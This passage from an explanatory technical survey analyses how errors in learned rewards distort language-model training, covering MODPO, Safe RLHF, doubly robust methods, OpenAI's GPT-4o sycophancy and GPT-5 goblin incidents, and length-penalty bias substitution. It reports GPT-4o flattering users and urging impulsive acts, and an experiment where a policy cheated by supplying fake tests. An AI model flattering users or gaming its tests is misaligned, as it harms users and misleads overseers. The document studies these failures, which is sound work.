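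Collecting more helpfulness comparisons would not change this. With n comparisons of A and B, the estimated gap in r1 has a standard error of about 2/√n, which becomes 10/√n in the policy's log-odds. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons reduces the latter from 1.0 to 0.1, but the shift from the safety model's error stays at 1.0.

The loss treats the margin as known, so training fits the policy to whatever margin is supplied. At the optimum, the expression inside σ predicts the judges' helpfulness choices perfectly even if the safety scores are nonsense. Checking those predictions against new helpfulness comparisons would therefore not reveal errors in the safety scores.

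Zhou and colleagues describe an extreme case in which coin flips replace the preference labels. Random labels favour no response, so r1 is the same for every response to a prompt, and the policy optimises only the margin reward. They suggest this as a way to use MODPO when no preference data exists.

The derivation assumes that both orders of a pair appear as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but real datasets usually have one label per pair. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) point out in *Unified Preference Optimization* that each labelled pair always pushes the policy towards the preferred response, and that this push shrinks towards zero when the auxiliary model strongly favours the rejected one. With limited data, an auxiliary model may therefore have less influence than the formula implies, whether that influence is helpful or harmful. When they trained LLaMA-13B with rewards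 for safety and readability, MODPO scored 0.29 on readability, the same as plain DPO, and was only slightly safer.

Zhou and colleagues had better results with data that included separate safety judgements. MODPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning did, using 4.0 GPU hours per model instead of 13.8. In a second task, answering questions from a source text, they evaluated the policies with the same kind of learned scores used in training, so a policy that learned an error in an auxiliary score could appear to have improved. When the factuality score had a high weight, some models learned to copy passages from the source, which avoids false statements but isn't what most people want from an answer.

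### A learned cost as a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats safety as a constraint instead of part of the reward. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model, whose score, ĉ, is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. The policy is then trained to maximise the average helpfulness reward while keeping the average learned cost below a limit.

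To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts ν · ĉ from the reward. It raises the multiplier ν when the average cost is too high and lowers it when there is room to spare. For a given ν, the optimal policy with a KL penalty is proportional to

π_ref · exp((r̂ − ν · ĉ)/β).

If ĉ = c + e_c, where c is the true cost, the error contributes a factor of exp(−ν · e_c/β). Responses whose cost the model underestimates have a negative e_c, so they become more likely. Raising ν to enforce a stricter limit also magnifies the effect of these errors.

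An invented example with β = 1 shows how large this effect can be. For a dangerous question, a safe response has a helpfulness reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Two harmful responses each have a helpfulness reward of 2 and a true cost of 2, but the cost model assigns one of them a cost of −1.

| Policy | Safe | Harmful, detected | Harmful, missed | Mean learned cost | Mean true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
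| Reference | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Trained, limit of 0 | 41% | 33% | 25% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Trained, limit of −0.9 | 60% | 3% | 37% | −0.90 | 0.21 |

With the stricter limit, the cost model detects harm in 3% of responses, down from 35%, but 40% are still harmful. No limit can bring the harmful share below 38%, because the cost model gives the harmful response it misses the same score as the safe one, and the helpfulness reward is higher for the harmful one. With a correct cost model, the stricter limit would have reduced harmful responses to 3%.

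The real results were much better than this. Human labellers found that harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training. Because people made these judgements, the improvement can't be an artefact of the cost model. But Dai and colleagues collected new labels on the current model's responses in every round, and from the second round researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The result is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for relying on a fixed cost model. The cost model distinguished safe from unsafe responses with 95.62% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two, which suggests that the later responses were harder to classify, though the test data also changed.

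Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every response, then relaxed it to a limit on the average because the stricter version was hard to train. An average allows many very safe responses to offset a few dangerous ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Making the condition on a learned cost stricter does not correct the cost model's errors.

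The same paper proposes leaving the language model unchanged and balancing reward against cost during text generation. A developer who found a fault in the cost model could then fix it without retraining the language model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* makes a more general economic case for applying preferences after training when objectives may change, provided users can apply them well.

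### An auxiliary reward made of random numbers

Badrinath and colleagues tested what happens when the auxiliary reward contains no information at all. Their method adds a term to the preference loss that makes the responses in the training data more likely, each with a weight of

exp(5 · (R − V)),

where R is the response's auxiliary reward and V is a learned baseline for its prompt. In the test, R was a random number between 0 and 1.

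GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained LLaMA-13B's answers with the dataset's preferred answers for helpfulness, safety and conciseness. The model trained with the random reward won 47.4% of the time (±4.4 points), against 44.8% (±4.3) for the version trained with real safety and readability rewards. The random reward therefore caused no visible loss of quality, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a drop of about three points.

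With V at 0.5, the largest weight would be nearly 150 times the smallest. But these differences come from chance, regardless of what a response contains. Over the whole dataset, long and short answers get the same weight on average, as do polite and rude ones, so the network has no pattern to learn. Badrinath and colleagues show that the extra term then amounts to ordinary imitation of the responses in the data, with some added noise.

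Suppose, by contrast, that the auxiliary reward had a systematic error and were 0.2 too high for every long response. The average weight of long responses would be about 2.7 times what it should be (exp(5 × 0.2)), the same factor as in the MODPO example. More data would not average out this differential error. The same would apply to a reward that consistently favoured flattery, a problem OpenAI had in production with GPT-4o.

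The test is also less demanding than reinforcement learning, because the auxiliary term only reweights responses already in the dataset and the policy never searches for new ones with high scores. A random safety score may not make answers worse overall, but it does not train the policy to be safe.

### Correcting a preference model with its own mistakes

Some newer methods are designed to tolerate a systematic error in a preference model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts one such method from the statistics of treatment effects. The method trains the policy to maximise the probability that judges prefer its responses to the reference policy's.

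Let g be the true probability that a judge prefers a given response to one from the reference policy, and ĝ a model's estimate of it. Averaging ĝ over the policy's responses would carry over any error in the model. Xu and colleagues add a correction from the human comparisons, where Z is 1 if the judge preferred the response and 0 if not. In simplified form, the estimate is

average of ĝ over π + average of (π/π̂_ref) · (Z − ĝ) over the labelled responses.

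The difference Z − ĝ is the model's mistake on a real judgement. The ratio π/π̂_ref gives more weight to mistakes on responses that the new policy produces more often. The denominator, π̂_ref, is an estimate because developers don't always know which model wrote the labelled responses.

The labelled responses come from the true π_ref, so weighting them by π/π̂_ref is the same as averaging over π with an extra factor of π_ref/π̂_ref. Subtracting the true answer, the average of g over π, leaves an error of

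average over π of (π_ref/π̂_ref − 1) · (g − ĝ).

If either bracket is zero for every response, the whole error is zero, a property called double robustness. Suppose the true preference for a response is 50% and the model estimates 60%. With the right reference probability, the correction subtracts 10 points and gives 50%. If π̂_ref is a fifth too low, the ratio is 1.25 times too large, so the correction subtracts 12.5 points and gives 47.5%, which reduces the error from 10 points to 2.5.

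Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and the bound contains a similar product. The corresponding term is the reward model's error alone for standard reinforcement learning, and the reference policy's error for DPO. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01, though the bound also includes constants and terms from limited data and the KL penalty.

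The estimator was tested on generated film reviews, where it was known that the trained policy should win 68.1% of comparisons. Over 500 simulations, the estimate was far more accurate when either the preference model or the reference policy was right than when both were wrong. With both wrong, the estimate barely improved beyond 800 labelled pairs. But the wrong preference model produced random numbers, so the experiment didn't cover a model that consistently prefers something like length.

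The training experiments compared the method with several others on summarising online posts, using a reference policy known to be somewhat wrong. A GPT-4o judge preferred the method's summaries in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On a dialogue task, the version that assumed the Bradley–Terry model beat standard reinforcement learning 57% of the time but was about level with DPO.

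Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the same idea to reduce the noise in training. An auxiliary preference model, usually more flexible than the main one, labels extra pairs of responses. The loss has three parts:

loss on human labels − loss on the auxiliary model's labels for the same pairs + loss on its labels for new pairs drawn from π̂_ref.

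If π̂_ref is right, the old and new pairs have the same distribution, so the auxiliary model's errors cancel on average. If the auxiliary model is right instead, its labels match the human ones on average, so the first two parts cancel. Training then uses correct labels on pairs from the wrong distribution, which still recovers the true reward if the main reward model can represent it. When both π̂_ref and the auxiliary model are wrong, the remaining error is again a product, here of the error in the distribution of pairs and the error in the auxiliary labels.

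On film reviews, where the highest possible reward was 1, the trained policy averaged about 0.95 when both parts were right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was, and below 0.8 when neither was. On dialogue, a GPT judge preferred the method's responses to DPO's 78–81% of the time, and to those of a DPO variant built for noisy labels 53–64% of the time. The gains were smaller on summarisation, where the reference policy was wrong.

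Neither correction would fix the safety score in the MODPO example. Both compare a model's predictions with human judgements of the same attribute, but the human judgements in that example are about helpfulness. A developer would also need some human labels for safety.

### When both parts fail together

The product is small only if the two errors are small or occur on different responses. They may well occur on the same ones, because rare responses provide little data for estimating either how often the reference policy gives them or how much judges like them.

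Suppose that for 10% of the new policy's responses, the preference model is 40 points too high and π̂_ref is four times too high, while both are right for the rest. The estimated win rate would be 4 points too high without correction. The correction reduces this error only to 3 points, because the ratio gives the model's mistakes a quarter of the weight they should have.

The correction, like the reweighting of old comparisons, doesn't help with responses that the reference policy never gives. Xu and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that π/π_ref has an upper limit, but for a language model that limit can be very large.

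Very large ratios also make training unstable, so Xu and colleagues cap them. The cap has the same effect as an error in the reference policy, and it affects the responses whose probability training has raised most. If a response has become 50 times as likely as under the reference policy and the cap is 10, the correction removes only a fifth of the preference model's error on it.

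## Two OpenAI incidents: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. A year later OpenAI traced GPT-5's odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward it had applied only to one optional personality.

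OpenAI publicly explained both incidents but did not publish the reward models, the weight each had in training, or any ablation (a repeat of the training run without the suspected reward). Its explanations are therefore informed diagnoses rather than experimental results, and interpreting them in terms of surrogacy or measurement error is an inference.

### How user ratings entered the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Teams test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves.

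The April update changed how GPT-4o used feedback, memory and recent data. It also introduced a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The new model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

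A made-up example shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and the feedback signal scores it 2 points above. The flattering answer's weighted sum is 0.4 lower than the plain answer's with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.2 higher with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of flattery by about 0.02 in the first case and 7.4 in the second, even though the scores from both signals are unchanged.

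Testing the changes one at a time could easily miss this. If the flattering answer starts 0.4 behind and each of three changes adds 0.15 to its score, any one change leaves it behind, but all three together put it 0.05 ahead.

Thumbs ratings may also encourage more flattery than ordinary preference data, because the person rating the answer is the one whose idea the model has just praised or criticised. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the misconception in it. They have not tested this, but they did find that public reward models, which had no such feedback from ChatGPT users, gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's false belief. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on the prompts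 where agreement scored higher and less common on the rest.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from every agreeing answer, equal to

β · log(m1/m0),

where m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. In the invented case, with one answer of each kind, the penalty would be 0.2, exactly the lead of the flattering answer. The catch is that a developer needs some way to detect agreement automatically. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector is noisy and that training against it may exploit its errors, so the correction adds another auxiliary score with faults of its own.

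### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Results generally looked good on the offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mainly tested for harm by malicious users. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

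OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of everyone else. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had talked to the model to judge its behaviour, reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users than to the subjective doubts of a few testers, and launched the model.

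Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the *New York Times*. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up an internal channel to discuss that problem. The investigation also reports that engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful. In the A/B tests, the standout was a version called HH, which users preferred and came back to more often.

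The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. The chief executive also described HH's predecessor, a version from late March called GG, as sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases extend well beyond the few days HH was in use, so they can't be attributed to the April update alone, but they show why excessive validation is a safety problem as well as an irritation.

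### A test that shares the error

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings, at least, were the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users overrate flattery when they supply training data, they will probably also overrate it when they try the finished model.

The test result, like a learned reward, is the true reward plus an error. Suppose an update lowers the true reward by 0.2 but adds enough flattery to raise users' ratings by 0.5, so the test shows a net gain of 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, users would prefer the new model in 57% of comparisons, while careful judges would prefer it in only 45%. Adding more users to the test would not change that 57% figure.

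Even a small test would do better if its errors did not favour flattery. If careful judges made 400 comparisons, they would prefer the old model in most of them about 97% of the time. OpenAI's expert testers came closer to this kind of test than its A/B test did, though they gave impressions instead of a count.

Shared error also distorts estimates of reliability. Suppose two scores each have a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so that λ is 0.5 for both. If their errors are independent, the correlation between the scores is also 0.5, so a developer can use it to estimate reliability. If three-quarters of the error variance is common to both, the correlation rises to 0.875, even though λ is still 0.5. CAST avoided this problem by measuring the drugs' effect on deaths instead of heartbeats.

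Whether the other A/B measurements shared the error is less obvious, since returning to a product is different from pressing a button. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

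This makes OpenAI's first proposed remedy look doubtful. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days before its longer account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If flattery also makes people want to return, rewarding long-term satisfaction won't necessarily remove the error. However, the experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, and people may tire of praise over months.

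Choosing HH from several candidates probably made the problem worse. This was best-of-n selection applied to whole models, with user approval as the score, so the winner was likely to be a version whose appeal to users most exceeded its real quality. OpenAI's later commitments, which are to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good, address the problem more directly.

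### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, with complaints that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

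With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more frequent, and a second analysis found them concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The prompt alone could explain some of this, but mentions had grown from one release to the next, which suggested that training was involved. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

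This is close to the test the covariance rule suggests, because a feature becomes more common when the answers that have it score higher on average. OpenAI did not publish the size of the score gap, but a small one would be enough. A rise of 175% multiplies use by 2.75. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap of β, which is a tenth of a point when β = 0.1, multiplies the odds by 2.72.

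The audit doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised it instead. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again would show how much the word itself contributes. The distinction makes little difference to the policy at first, because training makes a feature more common whether it earns the reward or only tends to appear alongside something that does.

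### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread, researchers tracked creature words during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Because the rate without the prompt started very low, it was still low after the rise, so the habit could spread to responses without the prompt and remain concentrated in Nerdy ones.

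Under the formula for the optimal policy, behaviour would not change where the reward was absent, but in a real network an update on one prompt also affects others. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test whether some other part of training had raised both rates instead.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used two small open models to test whether a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others. They fine-tuned a model under one prompt on answers that all mentioned a goblin, then measured how often its answers mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the other prompts.

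More distinctive prompts could confine the habit, depending on what the model had learned before. The table gives averages over three such prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under the distinctive prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the distinctive prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Under the default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the default prompt, then the distinctive one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

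Training under a distinctive prompt alone hardly affected answers under the other prompts. When it followed the default training, it raised goblin mentions under those prompts by more than 20 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences all its other personas, and that a habit spreads when training changes this default. Their experiment doesn't reproduce the incident, because their models imitated answers that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward that favoured an occasional one. But it shows that tests of a reward's side effects on one model may not predict its effects on a successor with a different training history.

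The same study tested a KL penalty meant to confine such habits to the training prompt by holding the model to its original behaviour under the default prompt. For the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty cut goblins under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the habit stayed as strong as before under the training prompt. In a separate coding experiment, the policy could earn full reward by supplying a fake test. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, and the default-prompt penalty reduced this to 0.2%. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but it seemed to prevent most of the improvement in genuine solutions. This comparison of accuracy is tentative because the averages come from three runs that varied by several points.

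### From one model to the next

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI attributes this to a loop in its training data. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic. The tic then appeared in more of the model's answers, and OpenAI reused some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data turned up many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same tic, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

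A calculation with made-up numbers shows how reusing a model's answers as training data carries a reward error into later models. Suppose goblins occur in 0.1% of answers at the start, and the faulty reward multiplies their odds by 10. The training data for each new reference policy is half answers from the previous model and half clean text, where the goblin rate is still 0.1%.

| | Faulty reward kept | Faulty reward removed after the first model |
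|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Second model | 5.2% | 0.55% |
| Third model | 21% | 0.32% |

If the reward stays, the error compounds, because each round of training multiplies a rate that the previous round already raised. Without that reward, the second model still mentions goblins more than five times as often as the original did. Auditing the second model's reward would not reveal the error, because it is now in the reference policy, and the KL penalty discourages training from removing it.

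It is not known how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers and how much from rewards still in place when its training began. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it relied on an instruction to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the Codex system prompt, which OpenAI had posted publicly that week.

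### Weight, scope and detection

If OpenAI's diagnosis of the GPT-4o update is right, user feedback had too much influence relative to the primary signal, and giving it less weight would have reduced the flattery. The goblin reward's damage, by contrast, appeared in conversations that the reward never scored. Judges who saw only Nerdy conversations might have found little error in the reward, because a creature metaphor may suit an answer from a nerdy mentor. Reducing the reward's weight would have made goblins less frequent but also weakened the Nerdy personality.

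Flattery was more harmful than the goblins and harder to measure. Once a researcher had put "goblin" on the list, anyone could count its uses, regardless of whether users liked the joke or reward models scored it highly. Even so, nobody acted for months after the first count showed a clear rise. No single word identifies flattery. The same praise can be deserved in one conversation and absurd in another, so a test for flattery needs someone to judge the user's idea as well as the model's answer.

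The remedies differed because OpenAI caught the flattery within days, when it could still restore the previous model. By the time it understood what caused the goblins, they were already in a successor's training data, and the previous version produced them too, so restoring it would not have removed them. GG's sycophancy suggests that the GPT-4o error was not wholly confined to one update either.

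## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model can try to correct it by subtracting a penalty from the score. Shapira and colleagues penalised agreement with false beliefs, and one of the most common corrections is a penalty on length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it got more factual questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers.

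### Biases in five current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models. Four were at or near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older design.

The test for length bias used incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. Each was paired with a correct answer of similar length, about 170 words, and then with a version of that correct answer padded to about 480 words. Padding should not affect how often a reward model picks the correct answer. The older model was no better than chance when the lengths were similar and did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for longer answers, and seem to have introduced a preference for shorter ones.

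All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the same hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Scores also depended on whether an answer agreed with the user, the order of the options, and how closely the wording matched the style of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as a direction, and removed the component along that direction from each response's activations before scoring. The method also worked for hedging and answer order, but it did not work well for sycophancy or model-specific style.

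### Training with three penalty strengths

The top-ranked of the five, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, supplied the rewards in the training experiment. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to maximise

r̂(x, y) − k · (number of tokens)/100,

with the penalty strength k set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 updates per run. Each trained model then answered 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset in its own words and gave the probability that each answer was right. As a check on general ability, they also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

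| | Before training | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The runs with k = 0 are the control. Training on the Skywork reward alone barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change in the other runs.

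The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points at k = 8, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

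The size of the damage is uncertain. At k = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling only 1,000 questions would explain about 3 points either way, so most of the width comes from differences between training runs. At k = 4, the changes were too small to establish with four runs. The experiment also used only one reward model and one policy. Refusals would lower accuracy too, and nobody counted them.

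### How removing one bias strengthens another

Language models can hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so longer answers may sound less confident. A reward for length then partly offsets a reward for confidence, and removing the reward for length removes that offset. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change in their experiment, but an example with two features shows how it could.

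Suppose the reward error is

e = 1 · length + 0.5 · confidence.

Both features are normal with variance 1 across the reference policy's responses, and their correlation is −0.4. The true reward also has variance 1 and is independent of both. The error is differential because the policy can change both features. By the covariance rule, training raises the mean of each feature by that feature's covariance with the learned reward, divided by β.

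| | Push on length | Push on confidence | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Length term removed | −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The reward now pushes confidence up five times as strongly. At β = 0.5, mean confidence ends up one standard deviation above the reference policy's, instead of 0.2. Answers also become shorter than the reference policy's, because the remaining reward for confidence favours short ones.

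All this would look like an improvement in an audit on the reference policy's responses, because the variance of the error falls by more than two-thirds and the reliability ratio rises from 0.54 to 0.80.

A weaker correction would not avoid the problem. Subtracting 0.8 times length would keep mean length exactly at the reference policy's level, but the push on confidence would still be 0.42.

In this example, the true reward is independent of both features, so its mean stays the same. If longer answers were slightly better, with a correlation of 0.2 between length and true reward, removing the length term would lower the mean true reward by 0.2/β.

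A length penalty might also strengthen sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned an answer when the user objected.

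### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the corrected one. They look at how the mean true reward changes and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changes too. A feature is spurious if, for a given prompt, knowing it does not change the expected true reward once the other features are known.

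| Mean true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the run with k = 8 as harmful substitution.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large, or because the targeted feature carried real information, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer. Testing weaker versions of the correction can distinguish these causes. If a weaker version beats the original reward, the correction was merely too large.

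### Why an audit cannot tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on an audit distribution can reliably separate success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. They do this by constructing four cases that look identical in the audit.

1. In the audit data, length, confidence and quality are independent and normal with variance 1. The true reward is quality, and the learned reward is length + confidence + quality.
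2. A regression on the audit data finds that length has a coefficient of 1. Subtracting it leaves a corrected reward of confidence + quality.
3. A developer applies both rewards to four reference policies. The features again have variance 1 under each policy, but their correlations with length differ.
4. Removing the length term changes mean confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence. It changes the mean true reward by −1/β times the correlation between length and quality.

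| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

All four cases share the same audit data and the same two rewards, so ranking accuracy, win rate and correlation with the true reward are the same in every row. Knowing the true reward of every audited response doesn't help distinguish the cases, because those values are also the same. Auditing more responses or checking for more biases doesn't help either. The audit doesn't show how features correlate in the responses of the policy that the developer will train.

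In Lamparth and colleagues' version, the correlation between length and confidence is +0.5, rather than the −0.5 in the table. Removing the length term therefore lowers mean confidence from 1.5/β to 1/β. They still call this substitution because their definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even one that reduces a second bias. With the table's −0.5, the second bias grows, and the proof works the same way.

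The result does not cover an audit of the reference policy's own responses. With such an audit, a developer who knows β can weight each response by exp(r̂/β) to estimate what training will do, but this works only for light training. In the two-feature example, the learned reward has a variance of 1.85, so 10,000 audited responses would, after weighting, be about as informative as 1,600 responses from the trained policy at β = 1, but only about 6 at β = 0.5.

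Scores that depend only on rankings also miss any change in the spread of the learned reward. Correcting the reward usually changes its spread, which affects training in the same way as changing β.

The proof shows that audit scores can fail to identify the outcome, but not how well they predict training results for real reward models.

### Measuring the trained policies instead

The matching positive result is that responses from the two trained policies are enough to determine the outcome. A developer samples from both, averages the true reward and each spurious feature, and looks up the outcome in the table. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. The result is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

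Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected reward model through best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two reference policies from different model families. They recommend reporting the change in true reward and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of scores before and after the correction. They also recommend fitting the correction on more than one audit set. In a simulation where the reward depended on the square of length, changing only the average length in the audit data changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

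Measurements are noisy, so by default the classification treats a change as zero if it lies within its margin of error. A small study is therefore more likely to find "no substitution" than a large one. Prentice's test had the same weakness in the eye trial. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a change matters and require the whole confidence interval to lie below that threshold.

### Thirty published corrections and two re-tests

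Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. Five included a setting in which the true reward appeared to fall, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Twelve others reported better responses from the resulting policy but did not track a stated set of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses, the feature that changed in the length experiment. This missing evidence does not mean that all 30 corrections failed, and many may work well.

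One re-test covered removing a direction from the activations, a method several of the same researchers had developed. The other covered the method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which fits a curve to score against length over many responses and subtracts it from the scores. Each of the five reward models chose the best of 64 answers written by a small Llama model.

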